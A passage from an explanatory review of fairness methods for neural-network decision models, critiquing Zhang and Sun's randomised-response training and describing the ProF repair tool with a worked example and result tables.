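Training then uses randomised response, a technique that hides sensitive information by sometimes replacing the true answer with a random one. Here the information is a person's protected attribute. The probability of replacement is set so that weight changes that would favour one value of the attribute over another cancel out on average. Zhang and Sun conclude that the trained network is fair for every possible input.

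Their proof does not establish this, because it concerns the expected effect of a small training step and uses a linear approximation. Real steps are random and finite. Suppose a network's score is the applicant's income times one weight plus the attribute s times another weight, a, where s is −1 or 1. The network starts with a = 0, so it is fair. If training replaces s with a coin flip, the expected change in a is zero. But the average of 64 random signs, one for each person in a batch, is typically about 1/8 away from zero, so a will probably differ slightly from zero after the first step. Two people with the same income but different values of s can then get different decisions if their scores are close enough to the boundary. Zhang and Sun limit the probability of a large deviation, but dependency fairness over the whole domain also rules out small ones.

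The test results are nevertheless good. Changing the protected attribute of each person in the test data never changed the trained networks' decisions, for any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. With ordinary training, between 3% and 74% of people got a different decision. Average accuracy fell from 80.84% to 80.17%, and the largest loss was on COMPAS, from 72.53% to 67.75%. Training took only about 2% longer than usual. The German Credit result is less informative, because the untrained starting network was already 75.55% accurate and training did not improve on that.

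These tests cover only the people in the test data. Zhang and Sun ran Fairify on the starting networks but not on the trained ones, so it is not known whether the trained networks are fair over the whole domain. A bank that wants an exact guarantee of this property can more simply give the network the same fixed value of the protected attribute for every applicant, so that the decision cannot depend on the true value. The network could still discriminate through proxies, as it could if the attribute were left out.

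### Repairing an unfair network

A bank may already have a trained network and want to change it as little as possible. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a tool that repairs such a network for a chosen set of people. The repaired network must give each of these people the same decision as everyone who differs from them only in the protected attribute, or who may also differ slightly in another feature.

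ProF first adjusts every layer except the last. For each group of similar people, it computes interval bounds on the last layer's inputs and uses gradient descent to narrow them. It also trains on a few hundred ordinary examples to preserve accuracy. The narrower bounds limit how much the last layer's inputs can differ between similar people, but they do not guarantee equal decisions.

A mixed-integer program then finds the smallest change to the last layer for which the bounds prove a single decision for each group. The program has one binary variable per group, which indicates whether the decision is positive or negative, so the number of binary variables does not depend on the size of the network.

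Ma and colleagues illustrate the repair with a small network:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), output = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

The decision is positive if the output is at least 0. The protected attribute x₁ ranges from 0 to 8, and x₂ may vary between −1 and 1. The output is 0.2 at (4, 0) but −0.6 at (8, 1), so two similar people get different decisions.

Interval bounds allow h₁ and h₂ to reach 14 at the same time, so the repair must shrink both weights from 0.1 to about 0.036 to keep the output non-negative. But h₁ + h₂ never actually exceeds 16, so weights of 0.0625 would be enough. ProF therefore uses linear bounds for this step, which limit the sum to 19.6 and allow weights of about 0.051, so the repair preserves more of the original network.

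In the experiments, Ma and colleagues repaired networks for 100 randomly chosen people from the training data. The table compares ProF with GRFT, the best of the earlier repair methods they tested, with results averaged over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

| Measure | Original | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|
| People treated unfairly among the 100 | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
| People treated unfairly in the whole dataset | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
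| Random inputs treated unfairly | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Change in accuracy, in points | | −3.32 | −2.27 |

ProF took 18 seconds on average. Its guarantee covers only the first row, and about 91 of the 100 people were already getting consistent decisions before the repair. In the other rows, the improvement extends well beyond those 100 people, but not to everyone. After the repair for race on the Adult data, 1.48% of the 48,842 people, or about 720, would still get a different decision if their race changed.

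Repair is most useful when similar people may also differ in features other than the protected attribute, because giving everyone the same value for that attribute would not guarantee equal decisions for similar people. In six tests of this kind, including one where working hours could differ by one hour a week, repair reduced the average share of people in the dataset treated unfairly from 6.68% to 0.52%. The guarantee again covers only the groups around the 100 chosen people. Chains of similar people therefore need not force the same decision for everyone, as they can when the property covers the entire domain.

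A repair that satisfies the constraints always exists, because a last layer with zero weights gives everyone the same decision. The program avoids this when a smaller change is enough, but the German Credit results suggest that the repaired networks may still give nearly everyone the same decision. Their accuracy was 69.67% whether the protected attribute was sex or age, about the same as calling everyone a good risk. Tests with random inputs and with four search tools found no unfair decisions. A bank should therefore check how many applicants a repaired network still approves and refuses before relying on its certificate.
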